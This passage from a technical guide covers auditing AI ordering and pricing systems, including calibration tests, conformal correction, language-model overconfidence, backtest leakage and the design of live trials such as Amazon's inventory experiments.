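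An auditor can also report miscalibration in money. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures it by the payoff users lose by trusting the forecast, either in one fixed decision or in the worst case over all decisions. For the umbrella order, the fixed-decision loss is $97 per order ($931 − $834).

### Testing the 90th percentile

Some gap between reported and observed coverage is always due to luck, so the auditor needs a test. The standard one comes from banking, where risk models report a loss that the bank should exceed on only a small share of days. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, introduced it in a Federal Reserve paper. For N orders, x of which had demand above the reported percentile, and a promised exceedance rate p, the statistic is as follows (the formula is in *Method to backtest VaR violation using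 the Kupiec statistics*, the documentation of a software package):

LR = −2 × ln [ (1 − p)^(N−x) × p^x / ( (1 − x/N)^(N−x) × (x/N)^x ) ]

The likelihood ratio divides the probability of the observed record under the promised rate by its probability under the rate that fits the record best. In 250 independent orders, 25 should exceed the 90th percentile. If 40 do, the observed rate is 16%, and the ratio divides the probability of that record at a 10% rate by its probability at a 16% rate.

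LR = 2 × [210 × ln(0.84/0.90) + 40 × ln(0.16/0.10)] = 2 × (−14.49 + 18.80) ≈ 8.6

A calibrated system would produce a statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the auditor rejects the claim. Between 17 and 34 exceedances would have passed. Fewer than 17 would have failed because the reported percentile would have been too high, and the company would have been paying for stock it didn't need.

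The test has little power in small samples. With 8 exceedances in 50 orders, the rate is again 16%, but the statistic is only 1.7, below the 3.84 threshold for rejection. That threshold is also an approximation that works poorly when there are few exceedances. MathWorks, which sells statistical software, gives a simplified formula for a record with no exceedances, −2N × ln(1 − p). For 19 orders the result is 4.0, so the test rejects the system, although a calibrated system would have no exceedances in 19 orders 13.5% of the time. For small samples the auditor should calculate the exact probability.

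Censored demand, which undermines many other checks, does little harm here. If the shop stocks exactly the reported percentile, the umbrellas sell out whenever demand exceeds that percentile. The records don't show how many customers left without one, but the test depends only on whether any did. The umbrellas also sell out when demand exactly equals the stock, which looks like an exceedance, but this matters mainly for products that sell a few units a week. The same records can be used to test lower percentiles, since demand that exceeded the 90th percentile also exceeded the 50th.

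Coverage is hard to measure when the buyer orders less than the reported percentile. If the system reports 1,400 umbrellas but the buyer orders 1,000 and they sell out, nobody knows whether demand exceeded 1,400. Dropping such weeks would make the system look better than it is, because they are weeks of high demand. The auditor should calculate coverage twice, counting these weeks first as exceedances and then as successes. The quantile loss is harder to calculate because it depends on the size of the unmet demand. Calculating it requires weeks in which the company deliberately stocked more than the percentile.

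Shocks that affect several products at once weaken the evidence. Suppose the 250 orders cover 10 products in each of 25 weeks, and one wet week pushes demand for umbrellas, raincoats and boots all above their percentiles. If exceedances in the same week have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their total is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent orders. Dividing the statistic by 2.8 gives 3.1, and the system passes. The 250 orders provide only about as much information as 89 independent ones. Overlapping periods have a similar effect, as when each weekly order has to last two weeks.

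In *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, a European Banking Authority staff paper, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) tested European banks' estimates of how many small and medium-sized businesses would default on their loans. When the test treated defaults as independent, 16.7% of the lending was in categories where the banks appeared to have underestimated the risk. When it allowed for defaults that cluster in the same year and persist into the next, that share fell to about 3%.

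### Errors that cancel in the average

If 50 of 500 orders exceed a system's predicted 90th percentile, the expected 10%, the system passes the coverage test, but its predictions can still be wrong for almost every order.

| | Orders | Exceedances | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| Promotion weeks | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| All | 500 | 50 | 90% |

The shop overstocks in ordinary weeks and sells out in nearly a third of its promotions. Casellina and colleagues found errors that offset each other in a similar way among banks. On average, predicted default rates were 1.5 times the actual ones, but at some banks they were half the actual rate or less. The average looks prudent, but one bank's caution doesn't protect another's depositors.

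The auditor should therefore check calibration by subgroup, such as product category, shop, season and forecast horizon. For a system that relies on patterns nobody can state, the most informative subgroup is the orders that differed most from the surrogate model's predictions. If coverage is 90% overall but 70% in that group, the system is less reliable on the orders whose reasons nobody can check.

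Testing more subgroups raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent subgroups, each tested at a 5% threshold, a perfectly calibrated system would fail at least one test about 64% of the time. The auditor should choose the subgroups before seeing the results and check whether any surprising result recurs in later data.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measured how much calibration error is missed when results are averaged. It tested 14 time-series foundation models on 55 data sets. These models are networks trained on huge collections of data series, and a company can use them to forecast its own sales without further training. The average calibration error was 40% higher when measured separately for each step ahead than when the steps were pooled. Sorting forecasts by predicted value revealed further errors. When Moirai-Small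 predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10th percentile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted slow traffic in Seattle, 29% of the speeds were above its 90th percentile. Both models looked well calibrated overall because errors at high and low values canceled out.

Some models were poorly calibrated even on average. One, Sundial, gave 80% ranges that contained only 40% of outcomes. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) adds that calibration can get much worse at long range. On one set of traffic data, TimesFM and Moirai were almost perfectly calibrated 10 steps ahead but severely overconfident 1,800 steps ahead, although their central forecasts often remained among the most accurate. Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed better calibrated. Testing a model on next week's forecasts therefore doesn't show whether a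 retailer can rely on its probabilities when ordering winter coats in March.

### Correcting the ranges

A company can often repair miscalibration without retraining the model. One method is to relabel the percentiles. If the system's "95th percentile" has covered 90% of past demand, the company treats that quantity as the 90th percentile when ordering. On daily Seattle traffic, this kind of correction raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% ranges from 77% to 91%. But a single correction adjusts every forecast in the same direction, so it can't fix a system whose ranges are too wide in ordinary weeks and too narrow during promotions.

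Conformal prediction adjusts the quantity instead. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) gives the steps for a range with two ends. The procedure is simpler for an order, which has only an upper limit.

1. Set aside past orders that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each, subtract the reported 90th percentile from actual demand. The result is positive if demand exceeded the percentile.
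3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90.
4. Add it to every new reported percentile. If it is 120, a reported 1,400 becomes 1,520.

The corrected percentile covers the next order's demand with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the original model was and whatever the shape of demand. The guarantee requires the past orders and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change the probabilities. Orders from a growing business don't meet that condition, nor do summer orders when the next one is for winter.

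The guarantee also holds only on average. *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (2024) notes that it doesn't apply to each set of circumstances separately, and that the basic method gives every case a range of the same width. Adding 120 umbrellas to each order may bring coverage to 90% overall but leave promotion weeks about as short of stock as before.

Censoring also limits this correction. Suppose the shop stocked the reported percentile each time and sold out in 16 of the 99 weeks. Those 16 weeks fill the top of the sorted list, from position 84 up, and their values are unknown because nobody counted the customers who left. The correction needs the value at position 90, which would be known if the shop had sold out in only five weeks. Ordinary sales records can therefore show how far to lower a percentile that is too high, but not how far to raise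 one that is too low. To find out how far to raise it, the company has to overstock on purpose for a while.

Any correction relies on the future resembling the past. In the foundation-model study, the correction reduced overall calibration error by 67% when fitted to randomly chosen periods, but by 37% when fitted to the earliest periods and tested on later ones, as a company would have to do. Zillow's simulations likewise looked reassuring until the housing market changed. A good calibration record is therefore reliable only while conditions stay similar, and a company needs an alert for when they change.

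### How sure are language models?

A language model that sets orders can report its confidence in words or numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Their reported confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On one of the hardest tasks, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34% when the true chance of being right was under 10%. If purchasing works the same way, a model's confidence will be most inflated for new products and unusual deals.

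Ranges were worse calibrated. Epstein and colleagues asked small, cheap models to estimate quantities such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and found that ranges with a stated confidence of 99% contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking for 99% confidence instead of 90% barely helped, raising the share of GPT-4o-mini's ranges that contained the answer from 63% to 64%. A buyer who asked such a model for a 99th percentile would have got much the same number as for the 90th. Conformal correction brought coverage close to the stated levels.

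Newer and larger models often score better, but the improvement is uneven. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable. Li, Li and Cong asked six models without access to news about events on a prediction market, and separately examined events after the models' training data ended. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four models whether cancer drug trials would be completed.

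| Task | Brier score of a simple baseline | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.188 (always 25%) | 0.103 | 0.367 |
| Prediction-market events | 0.216 (base rate) | 0.183 | 0.234 |
| Completion of cancer trials | 0.193 (base rate) | 0.101 | 0.223 |

In each study, at least one model did worse than a forecaster who ignored the question. Five of the 15 models did so on the multiple-choice questions, where the most accurate model did not have the lowest Brier score. DeepSeek did worst in the cancer study, answering exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials. Across repeated runs, about a fifth of its forecasts switched from one extreme to the other. Recalibration improved its score to 0.148, better than the base rate, so its answers had contained useful information even though the probabilities were unusable as reported.

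A model's stated confidence may also differ from the confidence its internal numbers indicate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but it lies along a direction in those numbers almost unrelated to the one that governs stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence with this internal signal substantially reduced the calibration error. An auditor with access to the model's internals could score the internal signal and the stated confidence, then ask the vendor to report the better one.

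Many of the models in these studies are no longer current, and none of the tasks involved purchasing. The results are a reason for the company to measure its own model on its own orders, and to repeat the measurement after each update.

### A specimen calibration report

The auditor's report should show the probabilities the system reported, how well they matched the outcomes, and which cases are missing, because missing cases can change the result. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a model's refusals as 25% guesses instead of leaving them out. Models refuse most often on difficult questions, so excluding refusals would have made the model look better calibrated.

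Small bins need error margins. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most common formula, the Wald interval, performs badly for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1, and that alternatives such as the Wilson interval are reliable. If stock lasted in 20 weeks out of 20, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% and is therefore consistent with a true rate of 90%.

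The figures below are invented. They describe a retailer that orders 10 products each week. Each missed sale costs the retailer $9, and each leftover unit costs $1.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Demand stays within the reported 90th percentile for 90% of orders |
| Period | January 5 to July 12, 2026, with no change to the model |
| Cases | 270 orders (10 products, 27 weeks), of which 250 have a known result |
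| Coverage | 210 of 250 (84%); 95% interval 77% to 89%, allowing for shocks shared within a week |
| Kupiec statistic | 8.6 if orders are independent, 4.3 allowing for shared shocks; threshold 3.84 |
| Bins, by reported percentile | Under 500 units: 92 of 100 (92%). 500 to 999: 76 of 90 (84%). 1,000 or more: 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Subgroups, chosen in advance | Ordinary weeks: 171 of 190 (90%). Promotion weeks: 39 of 60 (65%). The 50 orders furthest above the surrogate: 33 of 50 (66%) |
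| Score against a simple baseline | $410 per order, against $520 for last year's sales plus a fixed margin, on 40 orders overstocked by plan |
| Excluded cases | 12 orders that the buyer cut and that then sold out; 8 deliveries that never arrived. Coverage is 80% if all 12 were exceedances and 85% if none were |
| Finding | Claim rejected |

The system's reported percentile is inaccurate, but the system costs 21% less than the baseline, so the retailer has no reason to go back to last year's sales. But it has good reason to stop using the percentile uncorrected in promotion weeks, when the shelves were empty 35% of the time. The 40 overstocked orders show how large the shortfalls were, and if enough of them fell in promotion weeks, the retailer can use them to set a separate correction for promotions. Orders far above the surrogate need their own check, since the 50 in the report may just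 be promotion orders.

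## Replaying history and checking the replay in live trials

A calibration report shows whether a system's probabilities match what happened, but not whether its decisions make more money than the incumbent, the company's current method. The cheapest way to estimate the difference is a backtest, which replays past data to see how a policy would have performed. A live trial can then check the estimate by randomly assigning real decisions to one policy or the other.

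### A replay, step by step

An auditor can backtest an ordering policy as follows.

1. Freeze the policy. Its training data must end before the replay period begins, and nobody adjusts it once the replay has started.
2. Move through the period one date at a time, giving the policy only the information the company had on that date.
3. Take the order the policy places and simulate the consequences. The delivery arrives, customers buy, and leftover stock carries over.
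4. For the next decision, give the policy its simulated stock, not the stock the company really had.
5. Run the incumbent through the same simulation from the same starting stock, and compare the costs.

The incumbent has to go through the simulation too, because the company's real accounts include breakages, late trucks and other problems that the simulation leaves out.

In the umbrella shop example, a missed sale costs $9 and an umbrella left at the end of the week costs $1. Suppose the incumbent policy restocks to 1,000 umbrellas every week, while the learned policy chooses a new target each week.

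| Week | Demand | Incumbent's stock | Incumbent's cost | Learned policy's stock | Learned policy's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | $100 | 1,100 | $200 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 1,000 | $2,700 | 1,400 | $100 |
| 3 | 700 | 1,000 | $300 | 900 | $200 |
| 4 | 950 | 1,000 | $50 | 1,200 | $250 |
| Total | | | $3,150 | | $750 |

The learned policy saves $2,600 in week 2 and loses $200 across the other three weeks, for a net saving of $2,400. But if the shop was using the incumbent at the time, its records for week 2 show only 1,000 sales, although demand was 1,300. A replay of recorded sales would put the incumbent's cost at $450 and the learned policy's at $1,050, so the incumbent would wrongly appear better. Censored demand tends to favor the policy that generated the data, because the records leave out every customer that policy failed to serve.

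Online retailers can partly recover the demand that sales records miss when a product is out of stock. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon did this using visits to the product's web page. For example, if 7,500 visits while umbrellas were in stock led to 900 sales, the conversion rate is 12%. At that rate, another 2,500 visits after they sold out would have led to an estimated 300 more sales, for a total demand of 1,200. The estimate assumes that the later visitors would have bought at the same rate, which is doubtful if some were the same people checking again. Most physical shops have no comparable record of visits.

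### Why replay suits orders better than prices

Replay works for orders because the same customers would have come in whether the shop had ordered 900 umbrellas or 1,400. *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) notes that inventory research conventionally assumes that orders don't affect demand or delivery times. Under that assumption, one past sequence of demand and delivery times is enough to work out what any policy would have earned over the same period. Madeka and colleagues also treat Amazon's selling prices as outside the policy's control, mainly because Amazon matches its competitors' prices.

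They prove a limit on how far such a replay can mislead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the replayed reward of every policy tested is within

(Rmax − Rmin) × T × √( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) )

of its true average. Here M is the number of policies, N the number of products, T the number of weeks, and Rmax − Rmin the range of possible weekly rewards. With 80,000 products and 1,000 policies, the error is at most 0.8% of the widest possible range, 95% of the time. With 100 products it could be 23%.

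The formula assumes that products are independent, which would not be true during a storm. It also assumes a complete history. If the company has to estimate part of that history, such as the demand it missed during stockouts, the error in that estimate adds a term that does not shrink as the number of products grows.

Replay's basic assumption, that stock levels don't affect demand, can also fail. A tall display of umbrellas attracts buyers who would have walked past a small one, and a customer who finds the shelf empty may not come back next month. Replay is safest when the new policy's orders are similar in size to the ones the company actually placed.

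A price affects demand directly, so replaying past sales can't show what a different price would have brought in. One option is to model how buyers respond to prices, but past prices can bias the model. If a shop cut prices whenever sales were weak, its records will show low prices alongside low sales, and a model that doesn't account for the reason for the cuts will wrongly predict that discounts reduce sales.

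The other option is to have set some past prices at random. Off-policy evaluation then uses data generated by one policy to estimate the value of another. A standard estimate is

V = (1/N) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where rᵢ is the revenue in week i, aᵢ the price charged and xᵢ the circumstances. μ is the probability with which the old policy chose that price, and π is the probability with which the new one would.

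Suppose a retailer priced coats at random in 1,000 shop-weeks, charging $100 with 90% probability and $70 with 10% probability. Half the weeks were busy and half slow. The new policy would charge $100 in busy weeks and $70 in slow ones. About 450 busy weeks had the price the new policy would set, and each gets a weight of 1/0.9. About 50 slow weeks also had the new policy's price, and each gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. If revenue averaged $4,000 in the first group and $2,800 in the second, the estimate for the new policy is $3,400 a week.

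About 40% of that estimate ($1,400) comes from just 50 weeks, so a few unusual ones could change it a lot. Longer plans are even harder to evaluate. If the retailer wants to know what happens when it charges $70 for four weeks in a row, only one in 10,000 of its four-week stretches will match. It has no data for prices it has never charged.

Random prices also cost money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how Meta collected such data for the system that bids in its advertising auctions. For two weeks, Meta added random variation of about 5% to bids on part of its traffic, which lowered performance by about half a percent. The logs covered 1.2 billion one-minute steps, but the researchers could not use them to choose the best version of the new bidding policy, so they used a simulator. The version they chose gained more than 0.5% in the simulator, but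 only 0.17% and 0.16% in two live trials, each covering about 50 billion ad impressions.

### Hindsight and repeated tuning

A replay can also go wrong by giving the policy information that nobody had when the order was due. The weather feed may hold the rain that fell instead of the forecast issued that morning, or last March's sales figures may include corrections made in April.

Small timing errors can change the result of a replay. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested a simple rule for trading shares: buy for one day after a headline reporting good results, and bet against the share after a bad one. The outcome depended on whether the replay respected publication times, and the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. A retailer can avoid this problem by saving a dated copy of every input as it arrives. If it has been overwriting old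 forecasts with new ones, an auditor has little way of knowing what the policy would have received.

Repeated tuning also leaks information from the test data into the policy, but more slowly. Suppose a policy is no better than the incumbent, and its measured gain in the backtest has a standard error of one percentage point. The best of 20 such policies will show a gain of about 1.9% on average, and the best of 1,000 a gain of about 3.2%, if their errors are independent. Variants of one policy tend to have similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it never disappears. The choice of test data can also make a policy look better than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that with four hand-picked data sets, 46% of the forecasting models in a comparison could appear to be the best.

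Software agents can now generate and test trading or ordering rules far faster than people can, so the number of attempts matters more. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) proposes that a system that searches for strategies should automatically record how many it has tried, and that every reported result should come with a version reduced to account for that number. An auditor should ask for the count. The company should also lock away a final stretch of history and use it once, after all tuning is finished. If the policy fails on it and the team then changes the policy, that stretch is no longer a clean test.

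### Models that saw the test period in training

A company that builds its own policy can make sure the training data ends before the replay begins. It has less control over a language or forecasting model that it buys. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, points out that even if such a model is given only historical documents, its training data may have included later events.

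Most of the evidence comes from share trading. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower over six months of 2024 than over six months of 2021, although the market rose by about the same amount in both periods. GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered more than 85% of questions about past prices and market events. The agents also kept 69% to 82% of their predictions when the researchers altered the news and prices they were given.

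Those tests leave little doubt that the models remembered the market, but they don't show that memory caused the whole drop in returns. Two half-years are a small sample, and a model's knowledge also becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions whose answers emerged after the models' training had ended, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, a pattern that auditors usually take as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from the effect of outdated knowledge, however many questions there are.

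Even a faint memory of an event is enough to distort a model's score. If a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome gives a rush on umbrellas a 60% chance and the rush happens, the squared error is 0.16. A model that has partly memorized the event might forecast 80%, halfway from 60% to certainty, which cuts the error by three quarters to 0.04.

A more direct approach is to keep future information out of a model by training it only on text up to a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared such models with versions also trained on later text. In one pair, look-ahead raised the measured return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), an increase of 17%. The increase was 10% for a second pair and 64% for a third, which had much lower returns to begin with. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) also concludes that backtests overstate live performance by an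 amount that depends on the strategy. A retailer therefore can't take a correction factor from these studies and has to test its own system.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a result that this instruction leaves a 52% gap to true ignorance. It is better to test what the model recalls. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks a model about a company, giving it only the name, stock symbol and date. If the model's forecasts are more accurate in the cases it can recall, memory is probably contributing. A retailer could run the same test by giving the model only a town, a product category and a week.

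Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure the leak. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error at the date the model's training data ends. Without leakage, accuracy should change gradually over time, so a jump at that date suggests the model had memorized earlier outcomes. The second is to run another model whose training ended before the whole test period, and subtract its change in accuracy from that of the first model. Using these methods on leading models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear case of leakage. Five other cases looked suspicious on the simple comparison but showed no significant leakage at the dates tested.

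The cleanest test period is the time since training ended, which is short for new models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists stated cutoffs as late as June 2026. In early December 2026, a retailer using a model with a June cutoff has about five months of clean data, without a complete Christmas season.

A retailer's sales records are private, but a language model may still have read about the wet spring, the craze for transparent umbrellas and the retailer's own quarterly results. Meyer and colleagues describe this problem in forecasting models trained on collections of data series, and call it indirect leakage. For example, a model trained on German share prices through the pandemic crash has learned something about American share prices over the same weeks. Direct leakage is common too. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 data sets across 22 published models and found that only 6% had never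 been used to train any of the models. In documented cases of overlap, test scores were more than 50% better.

The effect is not always that large. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) examined daily rainfall records from American weather stations. Chronos, a family of forecasting models, had some stations' records in its training files but not those of neighboring stations. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, the researchers concluded that any advantage from having seen a record was below about 5% or 6% of the model's prediction loss. They then planted copies of records in the training data of six models. The copies made a detectable difference after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, except in one model that showed none after 320. They estimated that Chronos had seen each day of these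 records about once in its original training.

Their limit covers one kind of data and leaves out the benefit of knowing American weather in general, which both groups of stations shared. Still, it suggests that a retailer should look first at models fine-tuned on its own sales. A model that passed once over public data may have gained little from it. But if a vendor has trained a model on the retailer's sales dozens of times over, it should have to show that the training data excluded the replay period.

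### Amazon's inventory trials

Amazon has published an unusually complete record of an inventory replay and the live trials that followed. Madeka and colleagues trained a neural network to set order quantities directly, using 104 weeks of data on 80,000 products, then replayed the last 19 weeks of the data. They scored each policy against an "oracle" that knew all future demand, prices, costs and delivery times. The learned policy earned 79% as much as the oracle, while a policy based on the newsvendor rule earned 65%. Both policies began that comparison with the stock the newsvendor policy would have left. When both began with empty shelves, the figures were 58% and 29%, so changing only the starting stock meant that the learned policy earned twice as much as the newsvendor policy instead of about a fifth more.

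The simulator assumed that each order arrived in a single delivery, that suppliers always sent the full amount, and that they set no minimum quantities. Madeka and colleagues warned that these simplifications could make the comparison between policies meaningless. If suppliers often send less than a retailer orders, a policy that always buys too much may do better in practice than the one that looks best in the simulator. They advised continually checking the simulator against reality.

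The first live trial covered 10,000 products for 26 weeks. Amazon randomly assigned each product to either the learned policy or its existing production system. The later paper, *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024), reports that inventory fell by 15.2% with no detectable change in reward, which is sales revenue minus the cost of new stock. (Madeka and colleagues put the fall at 12%, plus or minus 6 points, so the two figures are compatible.) The reduction in inventory is useful, but the trial did not reproduce the large gain in reward that the replay had shown.

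Andaz and colleagues then rebuilt the part of the simulator that handles deliveries. Amazon's real orders often arrived in several shipments over several weeks, and suppliers sometimes sent only part of an order. The researchers trained a second model on purchase orders for 250,000 products to predict how much of each order would arrive and when. On later orders, the model's probabilities for arrival times were accurate. When it gave a 25% chance that an order would be complete by a certain date, that happened about 24% of the time. Its predicted quantities were roughly 5% to 15% too low.

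To test the new simulator, they replayed the first trial in it. The simulated range for the change in inventory included the actual 15.2% fall. Because the result was already known, this is weaker evidence than a correct advance prediction. The match also concerns inventory, not reward.

In the corrected simulator, a policy trained there earned 17.8% more than a newsvendor baseline on a year of data starting in February 2019. The policy trained with the old delivery assumptions earned 9.6% more than the baseline. Andaz and colleagues acknowledge that the test favored the new policy, because they ran it in the simulator used to train that policy. Two more live trials followed, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products.

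| Change against the production system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator used in training | Original | Corrected | Corrected |
| Reward | Not detectable | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not detectable |
| Sales | Not detectable | +3.4% | +1.8% |

In trial 1, the policy ordered far more units but held less stock, perhaps because suppliers did not deliver everything. For trial 3, the researchers chose a policy that had held about as much inventory as the production system in backtests. In the trial it held 3.3% more, so the replay was a fair guide to inventory levels.

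The live gains of 3.5% and 2.7% are much smaller than the backtest's 17.8%, but they were measured against a different baseline. The backtest compared results with a textbook newsvendor policy, while the live trials compared them with Amazon's production system, which was probably better. The periods and products also differed, and remaining errors in the simulator may account for some of the gap. To separate these causes, an auditor would need a replay of the production system on the same products and dates as the trial.

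The backtest's narrow confidence interval, 16.9% to 18.7%, accounts only for chance variation in the sample of products and weeks, not for errors in the simulator.

Andaz and colleagues also used trial 3 to check an assumption behind the replay. The delivery model had learned from the old policy's orders and might have been less accurate for the new policy's orders. They found almost no significant differences in its accuracy between the two groups. Its quantity predictions were worse than in the earlier test, but by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that the cause was the passage of time and not the change of policy. Any company that runs a live trial can repeat this check with data it already has.

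### Designing a live trial

A cautious company starts with shadow running, in which the new system makes decisions on live data and nobody acts on them. This can reveal a broken data feed, an input that arrives after the order is due, or an implausibly large order. But it can't show what the new system's orders would have earned, because they are never placed.

The company has to decide whether to randomize the trial by order, product, shop, region or week. Randomizing by order makes little sense, because Monday's order affects how much stock is there on Thursday. Randomizing by product, as Amazon did, gives many units, but products can affect each other. Suppose the company sells ten more umbrellas a week under the learned policy, and six of the buyers would otherwise have bought a raincoat from the comparison group. The trial will show a difference of 16 sales, since one group gained ten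 and the other lost six, but the company has gained only four.

Products can also compete for warehouse space, a purchasing budget or room on a truck. Rawat gives an example of competition from Alibaba, where a learned system bid for advertising on behalf of merchants. It raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% in a trial with ten advertisers who shared no keywords, but by only 6% when a thousand competing advertisers used it. The small trial overstated the benefit of wider use because the ten advertisers had gained partly at the expense of others.

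To limit these spillovers, the company can assign whole groups together, such as all rainwear or all the shops in a region. This leaves fewer units to compare, since a chain with 40,000 products may have only 30 regions.

When even regions are too closely linked, a switchback test alternates the two policies over time. Rawat describes one at DiDi, a ride-hailing company, which switched its method of matching drivers to passengers every three hours for two weeks in five cities. Drivers' income rose by 1.3% on average, mostly in the larger cities. The weakness of this test is that each period affects the next, because each policy starts with the cars where the other left them. In inventory this effect lasts much longer. If an order takes a week to arrive and another week to sell, each period has to last many weeks, so the company gets only a handful of periods a year.

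Testing prices also raises a legal problem. Rawat reports that Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, could not show different customers different prices at the same time, so its researchers set new prices for some products and compared the change in their sales with the change for similar products. This works only if sales of the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. If one group came into fashion, the difference in sales would look like an effect of the price.

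The company should also keep a permanent comparison group, say 5% of products chosen at random that stay on the old policy after the trial has ended. A gain measured in spring may have gone by autumn, either because conditions have changed or because somebody has updated the model. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell a weaker system from a weaker market. If the new policy earns 3% more, leaving 5% of products of average size on the old one costs about 0.15% of reward. The group also supplies data that the new policy did not generate, which the next replay will need. (The old policy does need maintenance, or the comparison will flatter the new one.)

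### How many products a trial needs

Small gains need large trials. To compare two averages, the number of independent units required in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)²

where σ is the standard deviation between units and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. Suppose weekly profit per product has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and the company wants to detect a gain of 2%. Then σ/d is 1/0.02, or 50, and n is 2 × 7.85 × 2,500, which comes to about 39,000 products in each group.

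Retail figures are often more spread out than that because a few products sell thousands of times as much as the rest. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, the trial needs about 157,000 products in each group. Shared shocks raise that number further, for the same reason they weakened the coverage test.

With 5,000 products in each group and a standard deviation equal to the mean, a gain would have to be at least 5.6% for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On those assumptions, the first Amazon trial could easily have missed a real 3% improvement in reward. An auditor can therefore treat "no detectable change" as evidence of no change only if they know how large a change the trial could have detected.

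The later trials detected gains of about 3% with thousands of products, so their measurements were presumably less noisy than this. A common way to reduce noise is to adjust each product's result for its own earlier performance. If past and present profit have a correlation of 0.9, the adjustment removes 81% of the variance, and the number of products needed falls from 39,000 to about 7,500.

The company should fix the length of the trial beforehand. If there is no real difference, a team that checks the results after each of five equal batches, and stops the first time they pass the usual 5% test, will still report a difference about 14% of the time. The trial also has to last long enough for orders to arrive and sell. Adding products doesn't make up for a trial that is too short, since two weeks of data from May contain no information about December, even with 100,000 products.

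### What a clean record allows

A trial that measures the average gain provides little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a system makes 10,000 independent decisions without a serious failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)^10,000. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a retailer that places 50,000 orders a week could still have an average of 15 serious failures a week. In general, when a trial has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of decisions.

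Whether a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. Ordering 14,000 umbrellas instead of 900 could waste $13,100, which at that rate averages less than $4 an order. The system in the specimen calibration report saved $110 an order, far more than such failures would cost. If one failure could cost $1 million, the average would be $300 an order, and the same clean record would not show that the system was worth having.

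The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent. Suppose the 10,000 decisions came from 200 shops over 50 days, and the main concern is failures that unusual weather causes in every shop at once. The record then contains only 50 independent observations, so it is consistent with a failure on up to 6% of days. If all 50 days were dry, it contains no information about failures during storms.

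Waiting for more evidence is rarely practical when the failure is very rare. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million decisions without a failure. At one decision per shop per day, those 200 shops would need 41 years.

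## What human review adds and where it does harm

No affordable trial can rule out a rare disaster, so most companies also let people check the system's decisions. A reviewer can usually override the system by changing a decision it has made or recommended.

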